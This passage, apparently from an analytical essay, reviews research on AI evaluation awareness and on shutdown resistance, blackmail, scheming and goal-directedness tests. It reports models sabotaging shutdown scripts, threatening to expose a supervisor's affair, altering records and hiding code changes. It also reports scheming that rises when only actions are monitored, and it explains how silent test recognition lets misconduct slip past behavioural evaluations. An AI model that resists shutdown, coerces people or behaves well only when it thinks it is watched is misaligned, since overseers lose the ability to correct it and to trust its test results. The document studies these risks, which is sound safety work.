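Google DeepMind's tests, which Phuong and colleagues published in 2025, require the model to act. Five measure stealth, the ability to reason about oversight and get around it. Eleven measure situational awareness, which here means whether a model can work out facts about itself and its surroundings and use them to reach a goal. The models of the time largely failed the tests.

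Partly for this reason, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated situational awareness "weakly implausible" in systems released up to mid-2025. It was the only one of their eight properties with more evidence against it than for it. The rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence and isn't a probability. More generous scoring could have changed it to "weakly plausible", mainly because SAD-style questions can't separate self-knowledge from memorised facts about AI.

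All of these tests share a problem, which is that asking a model about testing may itself suggest a test. Probes avoid this by reading the model's internal activity. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built theirs for Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, in four steps:

1. Collect pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they point to a test or to real use.
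2. Record the model's activations on both, and subtract the average for real use from the average for tests. This gives a direction in the space of activations.
3. Measure how far each token of a new prompt lies along that direction.
4. Average over the tokens to get one score for the prompt.

They then applied the best probe to four existing sets of deception tests. It classified 37% of the prompts in one set as test-like, and 81%, 94% and 100% in the others. If the probe works as intended, the model represented most of these tests as staged.

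### Reading an AUROC

Most of these studies report their results as an AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of tests a classifier catches against the share of ordinary prompts it wrongly flags, as the cut-off moves from strict to lenient. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary prompt. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

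Nguyen and colleagues' probe reached 0.816 on SAD, compared with 0.517 for a random direction and 0.584 for a classifier that used only prompt length. On transcripts, the best models in Needham's study scored about 0.83. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) gives the human score in that study as about 0.92. A later paper gives it as 0.819, perhaps because that paper used only the chat transcripts.

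Equal steps in AUROC are not equal steps in danger. Suppose a system misbehaves only when a prompt looks so unlike a test that it would make this mistake on just 1% of tests. If its scores for tests and for ordinary prompts follow two normal curves of equal width, the share of ordinary prompts on which it would feel safe to misbehave is

share = Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − 2.33)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

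| AUROC | Share of ordinary prompts on which it would feel safe |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1% |
| 0.71 | 6% |
| 0.83 | 16% |
| 0.95 | 50% |
| 0.99 | 83% |

The rise from 0.50 to 0.83 adds 15 percentage points, while the smaller rise from 0.83 to 0.95 adds 34. A system that steadily improves at recognising tests could therefore become able to hide more misconduct fairly quickly, even if no measurement of awareness ever jumped.

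### Does awareness grow smoothly with size?

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, claimed that evaluation awareness grows predictably with model size. They applied Nguyen's method to what they count as 15 models, from 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters, and took the best layer of each. The AUROC's distance from 0.5 grew with size along what they call a power law. They concluded that developers could use the curve to forecast evaluation awareness in larger models.

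The evidence only weakly supports the claim. The paper names only ten models in its four main families, and Gemma 3 is the only family with more than two sizes. It leaves out Alibaba's Qwen models, whose scores did not rise with size. A power law also can't continue for long, because the distance from 0.5 can never exceed 0.5.

In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) tested more model sizes within each family, scored probes on the SAD prompts, and asked the models directly whether each prompt came from a test.

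| Model | Parameters | Probe AUROC | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.711 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 billion | 0.791 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.690 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 0.754 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 0.730 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.660 | 61.0% |
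| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 0.586 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 0.873 | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 0.694 | 51.5% |

With 400 prompts, an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.024. Chance could easily explain the difference between the two largest Qwen models, but not Gemma's fall of 0.17. Larger Gemma models were also worse at answering the direct question.

The two papers contradict each other less than it seems. They studied different generations of Gemma, and both found that Qwen 2.5 does not follow the power law, but they disagree about whether to count it. Chaudhary and colleagues excluded Qwen partly because its models had reportedly been trained on benchmark questions. Manek looked for signs that the models had memorised the SAD prompts and found none, though their training data may still have included a good deal about AI testing in general. Excluding a family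 that doesn't fit is a poor way to establish a law, so the power law at best describes a few families.

Manek's results also raise a doubt about what the probes detect. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe worked best at the first of 48 layers, on activations taken before the layer's attention step. At that point the network has not yet combined information from different tokens, so the probe can only have responded to which tokens the prompt contained. It may have detected the typical vocabulary of test prompts rather than the model's recognition that it is being tested.

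Devbunova separated two properties of prompts that usually go together, their source and their format. Some prompts came from benchmarks and others from real users, and each kind appeared both in a rigid exam format and as free text. A probe trained in the usual way on Llama-3.1-8B classified 94.5% of real users' requests as tests when they were rewritten as exam questions, and recognised none of the test prompts written as casual conversation. When Devbunova trained the probe on all four combinations, it misclassified 7.2% of the rewritten user requests and caught every casual test prompt. This suggests a real signal beyond format, but all the casual test prompts came from a single dataset, which the probe may have learned to recognise.

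*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) makes the widest comparison, covering 37 open models from seven families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. On Needham's chat transcripts, 24 of the models did better than chance, and the best had an AUROC of 0.714. AUROC rose by only about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in size. Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, added 0.05 to 0.17 within a family. On Devbunova's four combinations, the best score fell to 0.622, and several models that had done well on the transcripts fell to chance.

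A slow rise in the score can hide a change in how models recognise tests. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models to explain why they thought a prompt was or wasn't a test. In models below 5 billion parameters, more than 90% of the reasons concerned the format or artificial-looking details. Near 12 billion, this share fell to about 60%, and about 35% concerned the prompt's purpose or a remembered benchmark. Testers can remove format cues and artificial details by rewriting the prompt, but the other cues are harder to remove, so the change matters more than the AUROC suggests. Six models from three families are too few to show whether the change is sudden, and a model's stated reasons may not be its actual ones.

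### Training runs and system cards

Awareness can also change a lot while model size stays the same. In a training run that OpenAI studied with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. Those two figures aren't enough to tell whether it rose steadily or jumped between two checkpoints.

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) followed Olmo 3, an open model family with public checkpoints, through its stages of training. In the 32-billion-parameter version, the share of answers with at least a weak sign of awareness of being tested was 0.9% after the initial training on text, 3.4% after instruction tuning, 3.8% after training on people's preferences, and 6.1% after training in step-by-step reasoning. Probes could already separate tests from real use after the initial training,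 and did so better after instruction tuning. Awareness thus seems to build up over training, more at some stages than at others.

Companies report on evaluation awareness in system cards, the documents they publish with new models, but the summaries describe trends more often than they give rates. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.8 showed hints of evaluation awareness and a tendency to reason about how its answers would be graded. It saw only modest effects on behaviour but called these "trends worth watching". In June it described the rates of awareness for Claude Mythos 5 as significant and "not always verbalized". For Claude Sonnet 5, it reported significantly more stated awareness than in earlier models, and better results than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment. These results are hard to interpret because the increase in awareness could have caused part of the improvement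 in alignment scores.

Different measures of a model's test awareness can disagree. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on Claude Opus 4.6, that model mentioned being tested less than its predecessor did, but Anthropic had other evidence that it could often recognise tests without saying so. Another commentary, *Claude Opus 4.8*, reports that one of Anthropic's measures rose for that model and another fell. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports internal signs that the model suspected a test in about 29% of the transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests.

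Heidari and colleagues describe an outside organisation that declined to give a verdict on the alignment of one of Anthropic's models because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

### When good behaviour stops being evidence

A rising awareness score is itself a warning, and it also makes every behavioural test less informative. If a new model misbehaves less often in tests than the last one, it may have better values or it may be better at recognising tests.

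An invented example shows that the test results alone can't settle which. Suppose four successive models never misbehave in tests they recognise. In the third column of the table, each model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real, and only the ability to recognise tests improves from one model to the next. In the fourth column, each model recognises 20% of tests, and conduct in real use improves.

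| Model | Observed misbehaviour | Tests recognised, if real misbehaviour stays at 10% | Real misbehaviour, if recognition stays at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8% | 20% | 10% |
| Second | 5% | 50% | 6.3% |
| Third | 2% | 80% | 2.5% |
| Fourth | 0.5% | 95% | 0.6% |

Both explanations predict the same observations, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1. But the fourth model is about 16 times as likely to misbehave in real use under the first explanation as under the second.

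We can also calculate how much evidence is lost when a model recognises tests and behaves well in them. Suppose a tester runs a model 100 times and sees no misbehaviour. A harmless model would always produce this result. A model that misbehaves in 10% of real situations and recognises no tests would produce it about once in 38,000 attempts, so the clean record favours harmlessness by a likelihood ratio of about 38,000. If the dangerous model recognises 80% of tests, it has a 13% chance of a clean record, and the ratio drops to about 7.5. At 95% recognition the ratio is about 1.7, which is very weak evidence. More runs help only if the model recognises tests independently each time, and a model that recognises a scenario as a test will probably do so on every run.

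The same discount applies to tests of whether a model resists shutdown, and to any company threshold that relies on a clean result.

How much real models change their behaviour is less certain. In *Value Leakage* (2026), adding a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the measured bias in almost all the models tested. Heidari and colleagues cite Knecht and colleagues (2026), who report that awareness has a limited effect on behaviour, and Deckenbach and colleagues (2026), who report that models that know how evaluations are designed score as safer.

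Nayan and colleagues tested 35 models, which complied with 18% of harmful requests on average. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the answer, as expected if models behave better when they know they are being tested. But it fell even lower, to 12.2%, when the prompt insisted that the situation was real, which doesn't fit that explanation. Both notes may have just made the models more careful. A drop in compliance when such a note is added is therefore weak evidence that a model saves its misconduct for real use.

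Discarding the runs in which the model mentions a test fails to correct for awareness if the model often recognises tests silently. Suppose the third model in the example recognises 80% of tests but mentions only a quarter of those it recognises. The model still recognises the test in three-quarters of the remaining runs. Observed misbehaviour across all the remaining runs is 2.5%, a quarter of the true rate.

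Silent recognition seems to be common. Heidari and colleagues compared probe scores with six models' written answers to the same prompts. The rank correlation did not exceed 0.19 in any model or layer, and in four of the six models it was no better than for a random direction.

Testers can also try to make models less aware. Singh and Chaudhary rewrote prompts to remove typical signs of a test and pushed the models' activations away from the test direction. Together, these steps changed the models' classification from test to real use for about 70% of 200 prompts. But they measured only how the models classified the prompts. Changing activations can also have other effects on behaviour. When Nayan and colleagues pushed Llama-3.1-8B towards "deployment", it became *less* likely to comply with harmful requests. More realistic tests are safer but expensive, and testers have to recheck with each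 new model that the tests still look real.

### Which results would favour a threshold

If awareness has a threshold, scores on tests that control for format should stay near chance over several models or checkpoints and then approach perfection in the next. The jump should appear in repeated training runs and in tests that require action, such as Google DeepMind's. Nobody has published such a result. The small gain per tenfold increase in model size and the rise through Olmo's training are modest evidence that recognition grows gradually. They are not stronger evidence because much of what the studies measured was format, and all the models were far smaller than today's most capable systems.

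If the consequences of recognising tests had a threshold, models would get steadily better at recognising tests while still behaving the same in tests they recognised and tests they didn't. At some level of recognition, their behaviour in the two would diverge sharply. With gradual onset, the gap would instead grow bit by bit, and testers would catch weaker models concealing things badly. For example, a model might behave impeccably with a real user it mistook for a tester, then misbehave in a test it mistook for real use.

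The existing scaling studies can't distinguish these two possibilities, since recognition would rise smoothly under either. Testers could distinguish them by giving every new model the same task in an obviously artificial version and a realistic one, then measuring how much its behaviour differs. They would have to confirm, with probes as well as questions, that the model didn't recognise the realistic version as a test.

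No single score can measure situational awareness, because a model may be able to identify a test when asked, notice one unprompted, or change its behaviour as a result, and these abilities do not rise together. The smallest Llama in Manek's study had the highest probe score of all 11 models but did no better than chance when asked to identify tests. Nayan and colleagues compared six measures across their models and found that only one of the 15 correlations was significant. Models that were better at identifying tests were less affected by how someone framed a harmful request.

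Relying on one score would also create a bad incentive. A developer who tracked only how often a model says it is being tested could train it to stop saying so, and the score would improve even if the model still recognised just as many tests.

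## Testing self-preservation and goal pursuit

A system that can recognise tests is dangerous only if it would act harmfully when it thought nobody was testing it. Some researchers look for this tendency by giving a model a chance to avoid shutdown, or to reach a goal by harmful means, and counting how often it takes the chance. Others measure how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue a goal, whatever the goal is.

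### Why a system might resist shutdown

Almost any goal gives a system a reason to keep running, because it can't finish its work once someone switches it off. Self-preservation is the standard example of an *instrumentally convergent* goal, one that helps with many final goals. Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that an agent may have several goals at once, including respect for what people want, and these could outweigh the benefit of staying on. He adds that an existential catastrophe would set back many goals, so an agent that resists shutdown in ordinary cases might not resist when its actions were about to cause one.

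Thorstad also discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that is relevant to how suddenly resistance could appear. Thornley considers an agent that can prevent someone from pressing its off button, leave the button alone, or try to press it. He makes six assumptions, one of which is that the agent doesn't mind tampering with the button as such. Under these assumptions, the agent will reliably prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen when it stays on, and will reliably press the button if it prefers what it expects after shutdown. The size of the preference makes no difference, so a tiny change in what the agent wants can reverse its behavior. Real models are much less consistent than this ideal agent, and the same model may resist in some runs and comply in others.

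### What a single rate mixes together

A reported rate of resistance is the product of three probabilities:

rate = P(notices a way to resist) × P(tries it, having noticed) × P(succeeds, having tried)

In an invented example, a model finds a way to resist in 20% of runs, tries it in half of those runs and succeeds in half of its attempts, so it resists successfully in 5% of all runs. Its successor finds a way in 90% of runs, tries it in a tenth of those and succeeds in 95% of its attempts, which raises the overall rate to 8.6%. Someone who saw only the two overall rates would think that the tendency to resist had grown, although the new model is five times less likely to try when it finds a way.

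The wording of the scenario also matters, mostly through the second factor. The earliest large study, by Perez and colleagues (2023), avoided the other two factors by giving language models questionnaires about their preferences. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (Davaripour, 2026) summarises the results as showing that larger models expressed a stronger preference for keeping their goals. It also reports that models with more reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. The study is now mainly of historical interest, but it was an early sign that the amount of training could matter as well as the size of the model.

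Stated preferences are fragile. Davaripour asked a small model to choose between accepting a shutdown and keeping the process running, presenting the options in both orders. In four scenarios, nudging the model's internal activations switched its answer to accepting shutdown, but each time in only one of the two orders. A study using only one order could have missed the change or overstated it.

### Shutdown in the middle of a task

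Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tested how models act rather than how they answer questions. Its researchers gave models a series of maths problems, which the model fetched one at a time by running a command. Partway through, the model received a message that its next request would run a script to shut it down. In its first report, in 2025, Palisade found that OpenAI's o3 frequently sabotaged the script, sometimes even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

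A later version of the study, by Schlatter and colleagues (2026), covers 13 models. According to Thorstad, they counted a model as resisting if it answered further problems after the warning. The three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When told that shutdown came first even if it interfered with the task, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. An instruction that shutdown had priority over "literally any other instruction" cut that rate to 2%.

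Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a simpler explanation than a wish to survive. The model has two instructions from the same user, to solve the problems and to accept shutdown, and has not been told which matters more. The researchers built a similar environment and tested Gemini 2.5 Pro in it, with 1,000 runs for each of several instructions.

| Instruction to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Immediate compliance |
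|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no advance mention of shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown warning may appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority, and the model should keep requesting tasks | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Shut down only after submitting all the answers | 100% |

With the clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run, out of 500 each. The fourth row is the most informative, because a drive to survive should be strongest when the model faces deletion. The third row is harder to interpret because it changes two things at once. Gemini had sometimes failed to request the next task because it treated stopping as the way to accept shutdown, so part of the improvement may have come from explaining how to comply.

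The first row also shows that results depend heavily on how resistance is defined. Google DeepMind counted anything other than an immediate request for the next task as non-compliance, including a harmless look at the files or an attempt to hand in answers early. Palisade counted only successful sabotage. A model that looked at the files and then shut down would have failed only Google DeepMind's test.

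Palisade's clarified instructions reduced resistance but did not eliminate it. In Google DeepMind's environment, they worked less well than Google DeepMind's own instructions, so the exact wording mattered even among instructions meant to be clear. Both teams found that wording had large effects, and both attribute much of the behaviour to a drive to finish the task.

Commenters on the Google DeepMind post disagreed about how worrying the results are. One argued that a clear instruction only outranks the dangerous reasoning, so the model may still work out that shutdown would stop it from reaching its goal but give the instruction priority. Developers cannot write an instruction against every harmful step that would help a model reach its goal. A defender of the study replied that resistance for the sake of one particular task is enough to explain the results, without a general tendency towards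 self-preservation. The first commenter answered that theory predicts this task-specific resistance, because a model that thinks harder will find that the same reasoning applies to more and more tasks.

I think the reader is right that a strong enough drive to finish tasks would be dangerous without any wish to survive. But the experiment can't show whether that drive would ever override a clear instruction, because little is at stake in a few maths problems. A tester could find out more by keeping the instruction fixed and increasing in steps how much work a shutdown would lose, from one unanswered problem to a month's work. Resistance that stayed at zero and then rose steeply would look different from resistance that rose gradually.

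Even if a model never resists shutdown in 1,000 runs, its true failure rate could be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. If operators shut down such agents a million times a year, that rate would mean about 3,000 failures. Thorstad counters that most of the 13 models gave little sign of a problem under clear instructions, and that none was in a position to do serious harm. Both points are fair, but the first is about how often resistance could happen and the second is about how much it would matter.

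### Blackmail and its disappearance

In Anthropic's best-known scenario, Claude 4 had access to a fictional company's emails, from which it could learn that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Thorstad recounts that the model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

Anthropic then ran a range of such scenarios on 16 models from several developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Fortune (2025) reported that some models lied, evaded safeguards or tried to steal corporate secrets. VentureBeat reported blackmail rates of 65% to 96% for leading models. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* explains that the researchers deliberately left the models no other way to achieve their goals, and that models preferred ethical means when those were available. The rates therefore do not estimate how often models would blackmail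 people in ordinary use. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use at the time, before the real intrusions by AI agents in 2026.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has never resorted to blackmail in the test, whereas Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. The company credits changes to its safety training. The later models are generally more capable, so they can still write a threatening email, but they are less inclined to send one, at least in this scenario.

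It is less clear how far the change extends. The scenario has been discussed so widely that newer models may have been trained on discussions of it, and a model that recognises a test can behave well for that reason alone. A 2026 follow-up on Anthropic's alignment blog describes other failures in simulated workplaces, in which agents altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript and coached a human proxy. These failures are less dramatic than blackmail, but they show that a model's score on one well-known scenario isn't enough to judge how it behaves in general.

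### What the experiments share with research on talking apes

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute compare this kind of research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. They take the possibility of scheming AI seriously but criticize the standard of evidence.

The ape researchers collected impressive anecdotes, such as one about a chimpanzee named Washoe signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. Herb Terrace hoped for similar success with a chimpanzee named Nim, but he recorded every session and analysed the whole record. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs. Nim's most famous "sentence" was 16 signs that repeatedly asked for an orange. Nobody had properly tested the more mundane explanation that the animal kept signing until a treat arrived.

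Summerfield and colleagues find similar problems in studies of AI:

- **Anecdotes.** OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had tricked a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a test meant to keep out bots. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model.
- **No null hypothesis.** Many studies compare a model with perfect behaviour, but a model can fall short of perfection through error or chance. In a study of cheating at chess, the definition of a hack included unexpected moves, which could simply be bad moves.
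- **Missing controls.** In a study of *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance, researchers instructed models to give wrong answers and the models did so. That result fits the hypothesis that models follow instructions.
- **Leading scenarios.** The blackmail story put strong pressure on the model and ruled out other ways of reaching the goal.

One suggestion is to retell a shutdown experiment with a harmless subject. For example, a model might be instructed to recommend one dessert but have information that another is better. If it wavered between the two, nobody would see a threat to humanity, but the test would have the same logical structure as one that pits a task against a shutdown order.

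This criticism is a strong objection to treating a rate from a contrived scenario as a forecast, but a weaker reason for comfort. Summerfield and colleagues compare models to actors, whose conduct on stage is little evidence of what they would do outside the theatre. But an agent that plays a blackmailer with a real email account sends real threats, and the victim is no better off because the agent was acting. The danger therefore depends mainly on how often ordinary circumstances would prompt a model to play such a role.

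### Later designs

Several newer studies include the kinds of control that Summerfield and colleagues ask for. Google DeepMind tested a version in which shutdown comes after the task, which keeps the shutdown but removes its conflict with finishing the task. Davaripour compared shutdown of the model itself with shutdown of another process.

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, infer bias from contradictions between a model's answers. They show the model benchmark results for two AI systems, one in use and one proposed as its replacement, and ask whether to switch. The replacement always scores better on average, by up to five percentage points. The model answers twice from the same results, once in the role of each system. If it recommends keeping the old system when in that system's role, but switching when in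 the replacement's, its role must have influenced at least one answer or it answered partly at random. The *self-preservation rate* is the share of 1,000 scenarios in which this happens.

Of the 23 models, 13 had rates above 40%. The table shows seven of them, with their scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that roughly measures ability.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | Self-preservation rate |
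|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 35.4% | 76.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 49.8% | 28.5% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 68.6% | 31.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.1-Chat | 85.6% | 20.3% |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 85.7% | 77.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Chat | 90.3% | 61.3% |

Random answers can explain only part of this. If a model ignored its role and recommended switching with probability q each time, it would produce the self-preserving contradiction with probability q(1 − q), which is at most 25%. It would produce the opposite contradiction just as often, but Migliarini and colleagues found that contradiction to be extremely rare. Subtracting the opposite contradictions from the self-preserving ones would improve the measure, because an erratic model would then score zero.

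In a neutral version of the test, the model judged two other systems as an outsider. Its verdicts were closer to those it gave as the replacement than to those it gave as the system in use, especially for the most biased models. This suggests the bias comes mainly from reluctance to be replaced. When the difference in performance was small, though, the neutral judge often chose to keep the old system, as a cautious manager might.

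The neutral version doesn't show whether the model is biased toward its own survival or just toward its assigned side. A model that argued for whichever side it was assigned would score 100% on this test even if it didn't care about surviving. The test lacks a control, similar to the dessert example, in which the model represents one of two accounting programs. If the model were equally biased there, the test would be measuring advocacy rather than self-preservation.

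A low self-preservation rate can also be misleading. When Migliarini and colleagues used real benchmark results and the models' real names, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced in 51% to 100% of trials, depending on the challenger. It accepted replacement even by models with lower reported scores. Its answers may have been consistent because it defers to any rival.

The rates depend heavily on whether a model reasons before answering and on what it is told. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 85.6% to 41.6% when it could reason first. Telling the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B to accept replacement cut its rate from 33.2% to 3.2%, and telling it that it was being evaluated cut the rate to 19.7%. The version without reasoning still had a rate of 32.1% when told to accept replacement.

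*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) deals with leading scenarios by varying their elements separately. Each of its 400 scenarios gives an agent an ordinary task that it should be able to finish honestly. The researchers can add a long-term goal such as self-preservation, pressure to pursue it, hints about how to do so, and a statement about who is watching. Settings without goals or hints are meant to measure propensity, and the others to measure capability.

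In tests on five agents, scheming could occur at non-trivial rates even with every ingredient removed. Adding a long-term goal had the largest effect. Light hints raised the Qwen models' scheming close to the maximum rate, while OpenAI's o1 and o4-mini needed detailed hints. This suggests that the models differed in how readily they turned an intention into a plan. In several of the commercial models, scheming increased when the agent learned that someone was monitoring its actions but not its reasoning.

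These comparisons are more useful than the rates themselves, because Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one model had schemed in it during a trial run that included a goal and a hint. Scenarios chosen this way will produce high rates. Also, an agent that pursues self-preservation after its prompt gave it that goal is still partly following instructions.

### Measuring the pursuit of a goal

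All these tests ask whether a model will do a particular bad thing. A more general question is how hard it works towards any goal at all. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. To separate it from ability, they compare a model's result with what it could have achieved by using its abilities in full:

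GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

R is the model's average result, R₀ is the average result of random actions, and R_c is the best average result the model's ability allows. A score of 1 means the model used its full ability, and 0 means it did no better than chance. The researchers estimate R_c by testing the model on each part of the task separately, then simulating the result if it did each part just as well within the full task.

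One of their tasks is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall, and each measurement has a typical error of 10%, so measuring a block several times gives a better estimate of its height. With five blocks to choose from, the average tower is 15 cm tall if the two blocks are picked at random and 17.5 cm if they are the two tallest. Suppose a model measures each block nine times when asked only to estimate its height. With estimates that accurate, it could build towers averaging close to 17.5 cm. If it measures each block only once when building a tower, its towers will average about 17.2 cm by my rough calculation. Its goal-directedness is then (17.2 − 15) / (17.5 − 15), or 0.88.

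If another model measures only once in both situations and builds towers just as tall, it scores 1, because the method treats a single rough measurement as the limit of its ability. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on assuming that a short subtask needs less goal-directedness than a long task. A model that deliberately underperformed on the subtasks would also look more goal-directed than it is.

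"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and most fell short of full goal-directedness, a score of 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. All the models took fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro's output included a remark that it should probably measure again, but it built the tower without doing so. The models ranked fairly similarly across four tasks, so the score seems to reflect something more stable than a reaction to one prompt. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little.

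The shortfall is a form of unused ability, so it could allow a sudden rise in agency. If a new training method closed the shortfall, a model could become much better at long tasks without improving on any of the parts, and a tester who relied on scores for those parts would get no warning. The models in the study are now old, and the researchers left out reasoning models because those models often invented the environment's replies. Repeating the test on current agents would show how much of the shortfall remains.

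A model can also fail because it misunderstands its situation, even while pursuing its goal as well as that understanding allows. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases by having GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, navigate grids of up to 15 by 15 squares. They used probes to decode, from its internal activations, a rough map of where the model represented itself, the walls and the goal. On average, 58% of its wrong moves would have been right if that map had been accurate. A purely behavioural test would have counted those moves as evidence against goal-directedness.

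The same model was easy to distract. In a version with a useless key, it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. An agent can therefore pursue something nobody asked for without having a hidden plan.

The probes don't yet show what causes the model's moves. Editing the activations in a single layer, at the positions where the researchers had read the map, did not change those moves, and only editing all the layers at once had an effect. A tester could use such a map to help explain a failure, but could not yet use it to certify that a model has no other goal.

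### Skills that climb and rates that don't

Capability has changed much more steadily than propensity. The UK's AI Security Institute tests the component skills a system would need to replicate itself onto other computers and keep running there. The success rate rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. Like task horizons, these figures measure capability, not propensity.

A model's chance of completing the whole process could be far below 60%. If it had to use ten such skills in a row, with independent outcomes, a 60% success rate on each would give it a 0.6% chance. If the log-odds of success on each skill kept rising at the average pace of those two years, the success rate per skill would reach 90% after about 13 more months, and the chance of completing all ten would be 35%. Two endpoints aren't enough to establish such a trend, but if it held, the harm would rise steeply, as in the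 earlier 50-step example.

Self-preservation rates show no comparable rise. In the role-swap benchmark, the rates for OpenAI's chat models went from 32% to 20% to 61% over three versions, while their science scores rose each time. Claude went from frequent blackmail to none. These swings mostly reflect how each company trained each model, so they are about as likely under threshold onset as under gradual onset (a likelihood ratio close to 1). The much weaker Mistral-Nemo has a higher rate than either GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2, so the tripling between those two versions is not good evidence of a threshold.

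A nonzero rate also shows that such systems are capable of the behaviour. A single clear case of a model blackmailing someone in a simulation or disabling a shutdown script is enough to establish this, but no number of clean runs can prove that such systems are incapable of it.

To learn whether onset is sudden or gradual, a developer would have to hold the training recipe fixed and run the same scenarios on several model sizes and training checkpoints. It would also need to keep some scenarios secret, never train against them, and report separately how often the model noticed an opportunity, tried to use it and succeeded. Nobody has published such a series for self-preservation.

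The speed of these reversals matters because a training change that can remove a tendency in one generation could also introduce one. Suppose a change raises the chance that a system tries to copy itself from 0.1% to 10%. If the system would succeed in 5% of its attempts, the chance of a successful copy rises from 0.005% to 0.5%. If it would succeed in 60%, the chance rises from 0.06% to 6%. A shift in propensity after the system has acquired the necessary skills could therefore create a sudden danger, even if every capability had grown gradually.

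## Counting incidents against opportunities

Incidents come closest to direct evidence about R(A), the curve that links agency to harm, because they involve real defences, bystanders and operator mistakes. Capability trends show only how fast agency rises, and laboratory tests of self-preservation show only what models do in invented situations.

In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reviewed two years of its testing. None of the models had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. By August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI itself had all disclosed that agents in their tests had attacked outsiders. The number of disclosures can rise for reasons unrelated to how dangerous the agents are, so this apparently sudden change may not reflect a sudden change in the agents.

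### What goes into a count

The expected number of reported incidents is a product of four factors:

reported incidents = runs × P(opportunity) × P(acts, given an opportunity) × P(someone notices and reports it)

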